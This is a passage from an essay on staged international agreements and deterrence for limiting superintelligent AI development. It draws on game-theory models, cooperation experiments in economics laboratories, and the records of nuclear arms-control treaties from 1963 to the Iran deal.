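A conditional commitment is a better answer than a unilateral law to the objection that China would pull ahead while the United States held back. If American restraint ends whenever China fails to match it, the United States risks only the advantage China gains before the United States notices. That could still be too much if breakout time is short.

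### Deterrence without an agreement

Governments might also restrain each other without promising anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

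On this argument, a country that built superintelligence first might dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and either outcome could be disastrous for them. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop any such project before it succeeds. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally bomb the buildings. A government that expects this has little reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

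MAIM has an advantage over a treaty because a government that cheats on a treaty may lose only the other side's cooperation, whereas under MAIM it may lose the project itself. But rivals can sabotage only projects they know about. Suppose a government values success at 50, being sabotaged at -20, and not trying at 0. It will hold back only if it thinks its rivals have more than about a 71 percent chance of finding and stopping the project in time. Rivals might detect a huge new data centre that reliably, but probably not a breakthrough in training methods inside an existing one, and recursive self-improvement could leave them very little time to notice.

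False alarms are also more dangerous under MAIM than under a treaty. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is making a secret bid for superintelligence, and that spies detect 80 percent of real bids but also raise an alarm in 10 percent of years without one. About 70 percent of alarms would then be false. A false alarm might lead to a second inspection under a treaty, but under MAIM it could lead one nuclear power to attack another that had done nothing unusual.

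Deterrence therefore needs much the same evidence as an agreement, but lacks the access that an agreement could provide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang seem to recognise this, since they suggest AI-assisted inspections that would protect each side's secrets. The two approaches work better together, because inspectors could show that a suspicious project was harmless, and the threat of sabotage could discourage a government from expelling them. If relations are too hostile for any inspections, MAIM may still deter the largest and most visible projects. It offers nothing to companies in the same country, which can't lawfully attack each other's data centres.

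### Too slow or too weak

People who think the danger is close object that staged bargains waste time. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders said that anyone racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes", according to Common Dreams. Representative Ro Khanna also wanted a ban on self-improving AI, and on 12 September he said that Amodei's first plan "doesn't go nearly far enough" (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

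The second plan drew similar criticism. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that nothing in it "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Suppose a company now takes six months to build each generation of models, and AI assistance cuts that to one month. Even with a 90-day wait, a new generation would arrive every four months instead of every six. The agency would have to extend the wait to five months to hold progress at its present pace. Amodei's outline would allow that, but the agency would have to be willing to keep lengthening the wait as development got faster.

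Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project made the more basic criticism that judging models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. Approval might then let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. The criticism applies equally to staged agreements. If passing a test unlocks the next stage, a test that misses the danger is worse than no test, because it releases everyone from the earlier limit at once.

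A ban avoids only some of these judgements. According to WLRN, a summary of the bill defined superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Someone would have to decide which tasks count and which humans to compare the systems with. A model that exceeds most people at mathematics but can't run a small business might or might not meet the definition. The bill's pause could also end too early, since Congress could pass comprehensive rules before anyone had made the models safe.

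A ban in one country would also face the strongest form of the China objection. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Supporters could respond by proposing an international ban, but governments would then want proof that others were obeying it, and each might make its own compliance conditional on theirs. The choice between a ban and a staged agreement is therefore partly about how much to demand at the start. There is time to begin with limits that more governments would accept if dangerous models are ten years away, but a first stage in which governments only exchange information is a poor use of the time if those models could arrive within a year.

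### What early compliance can prove

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law, notably Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, observed that states keep most of their agreements even when nobody is likely to punish a breach. They concluded that penalties matter less than clear rules and help for states that struggle to comply. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disagreed in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states may comply so often because they choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose ones that require little of them.

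Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measure the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires only what states already planned to do will have perfect compliance and no effect. Deeper agreements usually give each party more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so they need stronger enforcement.

The earlier detection formula shows what this could mean for AI. Let x be the share by which the parties slow progress, with x = 1 being a full halt. Suppose each round of cooperation is worth x to a party, while cheating gains it 6x², because a larger slowdown leaves the others further behind. With the same weight of 0.9 on the next round, inspectors need a detection probability of about 0.67x to deter cheating. A 10 percent slowdown needs a 7 percent chance of detection, and a 50 percent slowdown needs 33 percent. Inspectors with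 a 10 percent chance would see years of perfect compliance with the first limit and widespread cheating on the second, even though the parties were no less trustworthy.

Early compliance is therefore good evidence of trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy party would probably have failed to comply. In the earlier example, A put the chance that B was trustworthy at 0.6 and needed more than 0.75 to commit fully. Ten years of compliance with steps that everyone finds easy wouldn't raise that estimate. If 90 percent of trustworthy parties and 40 percent of untrustworthy ones would keep a harder promise, B's keeping it raises the estimate to 0.77, just above what A needs.

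Strong enforcement makes it harder to infer B's intentions from its good behaviour. If the penalties are large enough that even a party inclined to cheat would comply, B's compliance is evidence that the penalties work, but it reveals almost nothing about B's intentions. This is fine as long as the penalties keep pace with the commitments, but it becomes dangerous if the parties treat a good record as a reason to relax inspections just as the stakes rise.

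High compliance doesn't prove that an agreement is shallow, because a deep agreement with good enforcement would have it too. Outsiders can rarely be sure what a party would have done without the agreement, but they can look for signs that it gave something up, such as cancelling a training run it had already paid for. A government that reports its large training runs for five years gives its rival good reason to expect more reports. But if the next stage requires the government to stop those runs, the rival will need inspections and penalties strong enough to deter a government that had been waiting until that stage to cheat.

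## Experiments on whether small-stakes cooperation grows

A party's good record on easy steps may reveal little about its intentions, but it could still change how others behave. Economists have tested this in the laboratory by having people play versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt for real money, usually with strangers they can't talk to.

### Why cooperation tends to fade

Many people are conditional cooperators, who will contribute to a common cause if others do. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured how common they were among 44 students in Zurich. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4. The students played once, so nobody had a reputation to protect.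 Each wrote down how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, knowing that their answers might determine their earnings.

Half of the students gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, or 30 percent, gave nothing whatever the others gave. Another six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

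Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly. Most of the rest tended to give somewhat less than the others, which could explain why contributions usually fall when people play such games repeatedly. Suppose each member who is willing to cooperate gives 10 tokens in the first round and then responds to the other three members' average contribution in the previous round.

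| Group of four | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All match exactly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All give 90 percent of the others' average | 10 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| One free-rider, three match exactly | 10 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| One free-rider, three give 90 percent | 10 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

*The figures show what each willing member gives.*

Cooperation fades even in a group with no free-riders, because each member holds back a little, which lowers the contributions that the others match. Fischbacher and colleagues call this explanation tentative because their students didn't play repeated rounds. The share of conditional cooperators has some independent support. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in a replication database, lists a 2009 study that found a similar share in Russia, though the other types were distributed differently.

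An AI agreement that required each company to be as careful as its rivals could erode in this way, because each company would probably judge its own efforts generously. A fixed obligation, such as delaying a model by a month, makes it harder for a company to do slightly less than agreed.

### Raising the stakes slowly

*One Step at a Time* (Asher, Nikolov and Ye, 2015) tested gradualism directly with 256 people in Beijing, most of them students. In each round, the four members of a group separately chose whether to pay a fixed stake. If all four paid, each got back twice the stake. If anyone refused, those who had paid lost their money. This is a four-player stag hunt. Members knew the current stake but not the later ones, and after each round they learned only whether all four had paid.

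The main comparison covered 54 groups over twelve rounds. They all faced the same high stake, usually 14 points, from round 7 onwards, but reached it in different ways.

| Stakes in rounds 1–6 | Groups of 18 in which all paid, round 7 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 3 | 3 |
| 2 points throughout, then a jump | 6 | 6 |
| Rising from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 | 12 | 11 |

Starting with small stakes was not enough by itself to sustain cooperation. About 70 percent of groups in both low-start treatments cooperated during the first six rounds, but more than half of the successful groups stopped cooperating when the stakes jumped suddenly. When the stakes rose by 2 points at a time, over 90 percent of successful groups kept cooperating after each increase. The share of individuals who contributed fell by only about 15 percentage points after the sudden jump, but one refusal made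 a whole group fail. This is a further reason to worry about the MIRI sequence's sudden jump to a ban on large training runs.

After a failed round, fewer than one in five groups succeeded in the next, and often none did. An overambitious first step can therefore do lasting damage. The participants in Beijing knew only that somebody had refused, whereas an AI agreement could limit the damage by telling the parties which of them had failed to comply and why.

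Gradual increases have a statistically clear advantage over a high stake from the start. Their advantage over the sudden jump is less certain, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6 percent of the time. Asher and colleagues registered the study five years after running it, so the registration can't show that they chose their comparisons in advance.

Over 90 percent of people paid in the first round when the stake was low, compared with about 60 percent when it was high. This difference is slightly surprising, because a player who pays gains the stake if the other three also pay and loses it if they don't. Paying is therefore worthwhile on average whenever the chance that all three will pay is above one half, whether the stake is 2 points or 14. Gradual increases probably worked by keeping people confident in one another. In a follow-up with 24 people, expectations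 changed with the results of each round and choices followed expectations, but the sample was too small to settle the matter.

In a prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the Beijing game, a player can profit by letting the other down. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson studied pairs who played a prisoner's dilemma twice and then moved on to new partners. Each player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The total at stake over the two rounds was fixed, but the split between rounds varied. A computer chose the split in five sessions, taken from an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, and the players chose it in three new sessions. Each session had 22 people.

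Pairs earned the most when they kept roughly two thirds of the stakes for the second round, and players gradually discovered this. In the two new sessions of 20 games, the share of players who usually chose to start small rose from 36 percent in the first six games to 54 percent in the last six. In a session of 40 games, it rose from 45 to 64 percent.

Keeping even more of the stakes for the second round made things worse, probably because a bigger final prize encourages the patient cheats of the earlier models. Starting small raised total earnings in the original sessions, but it did not get rid of these cheats, and cooperation stayed low in the high-stakes round.

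Who chose the schedule also seemed to matter. In the last ten games, pairs with a fairly even split earned 19 percent more when a player had chosen it than when the computer had. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that people took a partner's choice as a sign of character, though cooperative people may have been more likely to choose those splits. If the first explanation is right, a government could learn something about its rival from the timetable the rival prefers, before either side has taken a step. But a government that understood this could propose a reassuring timetable while still planning to cheat at the end.

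Five of the eight sessions come from the earlier experiment, so the newer paper is not an independent replication of it. Kamijo, Ozono and Shimizu reported in 2016 that rising stakes can also help in other coordination and public goods games. Offerman and van der Veen (2013) found an exception when they subsidized contributions in groups whose cooperation had already failed. When the final subsidy was large, introducing it quickly worked better than phasing it in. Gradual steps may suit rising demands better than rising rewards, so a government trying to revive a stalled AI agreement might do better to offer its whole incentive at once.

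### When the partners change

An AI agreement would have to survive elections, new company heads and the arrival of new developers. The Beijing experiment tested a change of partners by shuffling everyone into new groups after round 12 and keeping the stake high. At first, 86 percent of the people who had come through the gradual increases were willing to pay, compared with 74 percent of the others, but not everyone in their new groups shared their confidence. The difference had disappeared by the next round, and they earned no more than the others in their new groups.

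Adding new people to a successful group can work better. In Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, each group member picked a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff depended partly on the lowest number picked. Each member earned 90 cents if all chose 7 and 30 cents if all chose 1. Anyone who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents.

Large groups do badly at this game. In all five groups that began with 12 members, the lowest number fell to 1. Pairs usually do well, so the economist Roberto Weber started with pairs and added people, nearly always one at a time, until each group had 12. In nine groups, the newcomers had seen the results of all earlier rounds. Five of these groups kept the lowest number at 3 or above for at least two rounds with all 12 members, and three of the five reached 7. In three other groups, the newcomers knew nothing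 of the history, and the lowest number had fallen to 1 by the time each group had eight members.

This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from just 17 groups. But it gives the founders of an AI agreement some reason to show newcomers the full compliance record before they join, including inspection results that companies might prefer to keep private.

In one of the failed groups, the lowest number had fallen by one as people joined, so members began to expect this and lowered their choices in advance. Similarly, if the first few companies to join a pledge each won a small exemption, existing members might start to relax their own compliance before the next company joined.

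Weber also describes a follow-up in which four participants acted as managers who decided when to add people. All four expanded too fast at first. Two then started again, grew their groups more slowly and reached 12 members with lowest numbers of 6 and 7. This result favours admitting new parties once the existing ones have met a milestone for cooperation, rather than on a fixed date, but it comes from only two groups.

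People may do better still if they can choose their partners. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let people leave their groups and let groups merge. Most of the communities they studied developed large groups that cooperated fully. These grew from small groups whose members made the maximum effort and did not panic when results occasionally dipped. AI companies could likewise begin with a few trusted partners, but the United States can't choose a different rival to negotiate with.

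### Contributing in instalments

*Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) tested Schelling's proposal to divide a large contribution into small ones. The 240 participants played in groups of three, with new partners for each game. Each person had six chips, worth 10 cents apiece if kept. A chip given to the group's project paid 5 cents to every member, and the project took 12 chips to complete. Some groups had one chance to give, while others had four and saw the running total after each.

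With a bonus of 10 cents per member for completing the project, groups gave an average of 6.51 chips when they contributed in instalments over four rounds and 3.02 when they had a single round. The bonus was there to test a theory by Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews, who had shown that instalments help purely self-interested players only if completion brings an extra benefit. But instalments also helped without the bonus, raising the average from 2.65 chips to 5.16.

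The results didn't support Schelling's explanation either, which is that people give more over several rounds because each can stop if the others do. In the games with a bonus, participants did behave this way to some extent, giving something 38 percent of the time after their partners had just given and 14 percent of the time after they hadn't. But when Duffy and colleagues hid the running total in a version without the bonus, people still gave more over several rounds than in one, and about as much as when they could see the total.

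An earlier experiment by Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2001) suggested that reciprocity is one reason people cooperate more in games of this kind. Ashley, Ball and Eckel list it among the studies in which selective announcements of what others had given changed people's contributions. Information about others can evidently matter, but the hidden-total result is a reason not to assume that a staged agreement works because the parties monitor each other. They might give just as much without monitoring, in which case a successful early stage would be poor evidence that the inspections worked.

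Even with instalments, groups rarely completed the project. With the bonus, groups completed it in 38 of 300 games when they had four rounds, and never when they had one. Average giving over four rounds fell from 8.43 chips in the first five games to 4.97 in the last five. If an agreement needs a minimum amount of restraint to prevent a disaster, doubling cooperation may still not be enough.

### Cooperating when mistakes happen

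Players in the games described so far received accurate reports. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied what happens when a cooperative player can look like a cheat. They had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and in the main treatments a computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players saw their partner's resulting move but not the intended one. After each round, the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing.

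With that many errors, two players who are both trying to cooperate will see at least one defection in 23 percent of rounds. If either player stopped cooperating permanently after the first defection, their cooperation would last about three rounds on average, in a game that averages eight. Many participants were more patient. When cooperation paid well enough to be sustainable in theory, the most successful strategies did not punish a first defection, and many of them returned to cooperation after punishing a partner. Waiting for a second defection resembles waiting for a second inspection before ending an agreement, so the experiment gives some support to the earlier theory of false alarms.

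The comparison is imperfect because the reversed choices cost the partner money, whereas in a false alarm no breach has happened. More importantly, a player who overlooked one defection lost only a little money and could respond in the next round, while a government that overlooked one secret training run might not get another chance to respond.

### From students to companies and governments

That difference affects the evidence for gradualism most. In the Beijing experiment, everyone received 20 new points each round, so no loss could stop them from playing the next one. A first stage in which governments exchange notices of training runs would be similar, because a broken promise would do limited harm, but a long pause would be different if one side could use it to gain a decisive lead. The experiments therefore support small steps only while cheating on each step would bring little advantage,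 which might not be true of the last steps towards superintelligence.

The kind of game matters too. The clearest successes, in Beijing and in Weber's groups, came from stag hunts, where people only needed confidence in each other to cooperate. If the AI race is a stag hunt, these results are encouraging. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, the two-round experiment is a better guide, and there starting small helped but cooperation remained low when the stakes were highest.

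Growing confidence was also safer for the participants than it would be for governments in an AI agreement, because the participants received reliable reports. When a Beijing group had succeeded six times, its members knew that all four of them had paid each time. A government with six clean inspection reports would know only that inspectors had found nothing. If its rival had a hidden data centre, the slow schedule would make the government more confident when it should be more suspicious.

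Participants also knew exactly what each outcome was worth, and they earned little, averaging about $3 in Beijing, $15 in the instalment experiment and $21 in Zurich. AI companies would be risking billions of dollars, and they disagree about how dangerous the technology is, so a company that refused a step might not be planning to cheat.

Companies and governments may also be less cooperative than the individuals in these studies. An executive who would cooperate as a private person, for example, still has to answer to a board. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) reviewed experiments that compared groups with individuals, mainly in prisoner's dilemmas, and found that groups generally competed more.

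In other ways, the experiments made cooperation harder than it needs to be. Players in the Beijing and Zurich games couldn't talk to each other, sign a contract or ask a partner to explain a bad result. Governments and companies can do all three, and they can invite inspectors when an explanation isn't enough.

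## What staged arms-control agreements show

Governments have made staged agreements on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, with far more at stake than in laboratory experiments. For each agreement, it helps to ask what the parties gave at each stage, what evidence allowed the next step, who judged that evidence, and what kept the sequence going or ended it.

| Agreement | What released the next step | Who judged | What became of it |
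|---|---|---|---|
| Test suspension, 1963 | The other side's visible reply | Each government | Led to a treaty banning all but underground tests |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Fixed deadlines | Each government, using inspectors | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | The other president's announcement | Each government | Disputes over compliance |
| START I, 1991 | Fixed deadlines | Each government, using inspectors | Expired in 2009; New START followed in 2011 |
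| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | Progress on two new reactors, then IAEA checks | The IAEA for the freeze, each government for the rest | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | An IAEA report | The IAEA, then the UN Security Council | United States left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |

### Concessions without inspectors

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow soon stopped jamming the Voice of America. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up an emergency hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and in October Kennedy approved a sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

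The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 paper, and thought it supported Osgood's method. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg instead sees the treaty as part of a larger settlement over Germany, because Moscow wanted above all to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and a test ban that West Germany joined helped to do that. If he is right, the Soviet government had reasons to sign that had little to do with Kennedy's gesture. Kennedy also gave up little by making the gesture, since both countries had finished large series of tests in late 1962.

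Under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could check each other's compliance from a distance, without sending inspectors. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. An underground test can look like an earthquake, and the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections a year would settle the doubtful cases. Khrushchev offered three, and the Americans wanted at least seven. They therefore banned the tests they could detect from outside and still allowed underground ones. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

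After a failed coup in Moscow in 1991, President George H. W. Bush's government worried that the Soviet Union might lose control of its smaller nuclear weapons. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate, so on 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added more in January 1992. These commitments, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, covered thousands of weapons.

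The pledges included no inspections and did not require the two sides to exchange figures. An American official complained in 2004 that Russia had not done everything it promised, and Russia's foreign ministry replied that the pledges had been acts of goodwill rather than obligations. The State Department was still making the complaint in 2020. Russia may have kept most of its pledges, but the two sides never agreed on how to verify this.

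The initiatives still gave Bush most of what he wanted, because by 1991 the United States had little use for those weapons, whatever Moscow did with its own. Unverified steps suit an emergency in which each side is willing to act even if the other cheats. They are harder to rely on when a later step is safe only if the other side kept its earlier promises.

### Reductions that both sides could watch

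The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union had to destroy more because it had started with more.

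Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. Inspectors visited the sites to check the missiles against the lists, watched crews blow up, burn or crush them, and returned to confirm that the sites had closed. They could also make short-notice visits until 2001. The destruction was incomplete, because the treaty let both sides keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems.

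Each side also kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Americans at Votkinsk in Russia had the harder job because the factory still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The inspectors could measure vehicles as they left and X-ray part of a missile's canister, which was enough to tell the two missiles apart without dismantling them.

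START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, cut their long-range forces in three phases.

| Deadline after the treaty took effect | Missiles and bombers allowed | Warheads allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| 5 years | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| 7 years | 1,600 | 6,000 |

Each phase began on a fixed date, whether or not anyone had certified the previous phase. If one country fell behind, the other could complain to a joint commission or ultimately withdraw. Both countries met the final limits in December 2001.

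Under these treaties, declarations, satellites and inspections made up for one another's weaknesses. Declarations listed what inspectors should find at each base, satellites could look for missiles missing from the lists, and inspectors could see under roofs and inside missiles' nose cones. Suppose a government declares 400 missiles with one warhead each but secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. An inspector who opens one missile at random has a 10 percent chance of finding the violation, and ten such inspections in a year have a 65 percent chance. If the government instead hides 40 extra missiles at an undeclared base, inspecting the declared bases will never reveal them. Satellites would have to find the hidden base, and the treaties helped by prohibiting each side from interfering with the other's satellites.

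The end of the INF Treaty shows what happens when one of these sources is missing. The treaty's inspections stopped in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, in a programme that American officials later traced to about 2008. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. With no inspectors in place to examine the missile, the dispute lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

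New START's inspections ended years before its limits did. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. In WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, said that both countries did stay within them and that the United States could tell without Russia's help. But the State Department reported in early 2025 that it could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed under the warhead limit throughout 2024. Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads are inside a missile.

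The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did too, and President Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Trump said Russia had "grossly violated" the treaty. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes a different reason from Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, who thought a treaty with only one other nuclear power was inappropriate while China was building up without limits. China has refused to join talks while its arsenal is so much smaller. Two AI powers could face the same difficulty if a third began to catch up.

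That week, American and Russian officials agreed to restore high-level military contact and, as Africanews reported in *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026), to start new talks quickly. There was also reportedly a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which Lewis and Stein discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). In late September, after the six months had passed, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

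### North Korea: oil first, full inspections later

The United States and the Soviet Union had exchanged missiles for missiles. The Agreed Framework of October 1994 exchanged a weapons programme for energy. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and it was building two larger ones. It agreed to give them up in return for two light-water reactors, which are less useful for making weapons, and deliveries of fuel oil until the first was ready. The text and the American talking points in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994) set out this order:

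1. North Korea freezes its reactors within a month, and IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze.
2. The United States arranges 50,000 tons of oil in the first three months, 150,000 tons in the first year, and eventually 500,000 tons a year.
3. Once a significant part of the new reactor project is complete, but before key nuclear components arrive, North Korea lets the IAEA take whatever steps it needs to check the country's past nuclear work.
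4. North Korea finishes dismantling its old reactors when the new ones are complete.

Each side kept something valuable back. The United States could withhold components that the new reactors needed to work, and North Korea could avoid disclosing how much plutonium it already had. But the steps in the middle were large and depended on a construction project that would take most of a decade.

North Korea carried out the freeze. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* confirms that it stopped the small reactor and halted construction of the other two under IAEA safeguards. The American side fell behind. Clinton promised in *US President Bill Clinton’s Letter of Assurances* (Clinton, 1994) to use the full powers of his office to arrange the reactors and the oil, but he could not spend money that Congress refused to approve. Less than three months later,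 a Congress hostile to the deal took office. Oil often arrived late, and the consortium still had nine of 14 required protocols to negotiate when the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* reviewed its progress. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the promised reactors until August 2002, although the target date for completing both was 2003.

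Two months later American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea denied having admitted it. The Bush administration called the programme a violation, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) set out the options of continuing, suspending or ending the agreement. The Agreed Framework doesn't mention enrichment, but it commits North Korea to taking steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, which prohibited enrichment plants. IAEA inspectors couldn't settle the matter because North Korea didn't have to give them wider access until the third step.

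The consortium stopped the oil shipments in December 2002. Within weeks North Korea broke the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors, and in January it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then extracted plutonium from spent fuel that inspectors had monitored for eight years, and tested a bomb in 2006.

People who worked on North Korea's nuclear program still disagree about who wrecked the 1994 Agreed Framework. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, recalls in *Surrender Is Not an Option* (2007) that intelligence about North Korea's uranium enrichment gave him the means to destroy an agreement he already opposed. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that Washington gave up a working freeze on plutonium over a much less advanced enrichment effort. In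 2010 North Korean officials showed Hecker a modern enrichment plant. The plant confirmed the suspicion that North Korea wanted to enrich uranium, but it doesn't show how far the work had got in 2002.

Hecker seems right about the response, even if the accusation was true. The United States could have stopped work on the reactors but kept sending oil as long as the inspectors were allowed to stay. North Korea would have lost the larger reward, and the plutonium might have stayed under seal. It is hard to know whether North Korea would have accepted this, but the oil was the only reward the United States was delivering, so cutting it off left no other reward to withdraw.

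### Iran: a report that released the reward

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, did much better at settling who goes first. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. *Annex V*, a timetable from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), organizes the deal's steps around named days.

On Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, the EU had to pass the law ending its nuclear-related economic sanctions and the US president had to sign waivers, but neither would take effect until Implementation Day. Iran could therefore read the documents granting its sanctions relief before it removed any centrifuges. Iran also had to finish answering questions about its past nuclear work, an inquiry the IAEA's board closed on 15 December, according to the IAEA's *February 2016 Board Report* (2016). North Korea would not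 have had to account for its past nuclear work until its new reactors were well under way.

Implementation Day depended on an IAEA report confirming Iran's main steps. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, the council's earlier sanctions resolutions would end as soon as it received that report, without anyone having to vote again or declare themselves satisfied. The report arrived on 16 January 2016. Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, later told the IAEA board that Implementation Day occurred the same day "as a result".

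In that report, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the IAEA went through the required actions one by one. Iran had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at its main enrichment plant and 1,044 at another. It had cut its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms or less, removed the core vessel of its heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have made plutonium for weapons, and filled the vessel's openings with concrete. Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini, in *Implementation Day Report*, criticised this checklist for giving few details of how Iran had met each requirement, though they agreed extensive limits were now in place. But a checklist makes a good trigger because each item is a yes-or-no question, which leaves little room for bargaining.

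Later stages relied less on evidence. Transition Day, when the EU would end further sanctions, would come after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

The steps also differed in how easily a government could undo them.

| Step | What it would take to undo |
|---|---|
| Iran fills the Arak reactor vessel with concrete | Building a new vessel |
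| Iran ships out or dilutes most of its enriched uranium | Enriching more, over months or years |
| Iran moves surplus centrifuges into monitored storage | Reinstalling them, over months |
| The UN lifts its sanctions | A complaint by one party, then 30 days |
| The United States waives its sanctions | A decision by the president |

American officials estimated that Iran's steps increased the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The other parties wanted this, but it also left Iran exposed, because the United States could withdraw its concessions much faster than Iran could reverse its steps.

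On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal. The next day, Amano (2018) confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Trump had not claimed a violation when he announced the withdrawal, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018). He objected to when the limits on enrichment would end.

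The deal gave Iran very little protection against this. The United States promised its "best efforts" to sustain the agreement, and Iran said it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying (full text reproduced in USIP's *The Final Deal*, 2015). European governments did not reimpose their own economic sanctions, but most large European companies left Iran rather than risk losing the American market.

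Iran stayed within the limits for another year. From May 2019 it broke them one at a time, at first about every 60 days. Britain, France and Germany later listed the breaches in a letter to the Security Council (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*).

| | Limit in the deal | November 2019 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg | 372 kg | 8,413 kg |
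| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 4.5% | 60% |

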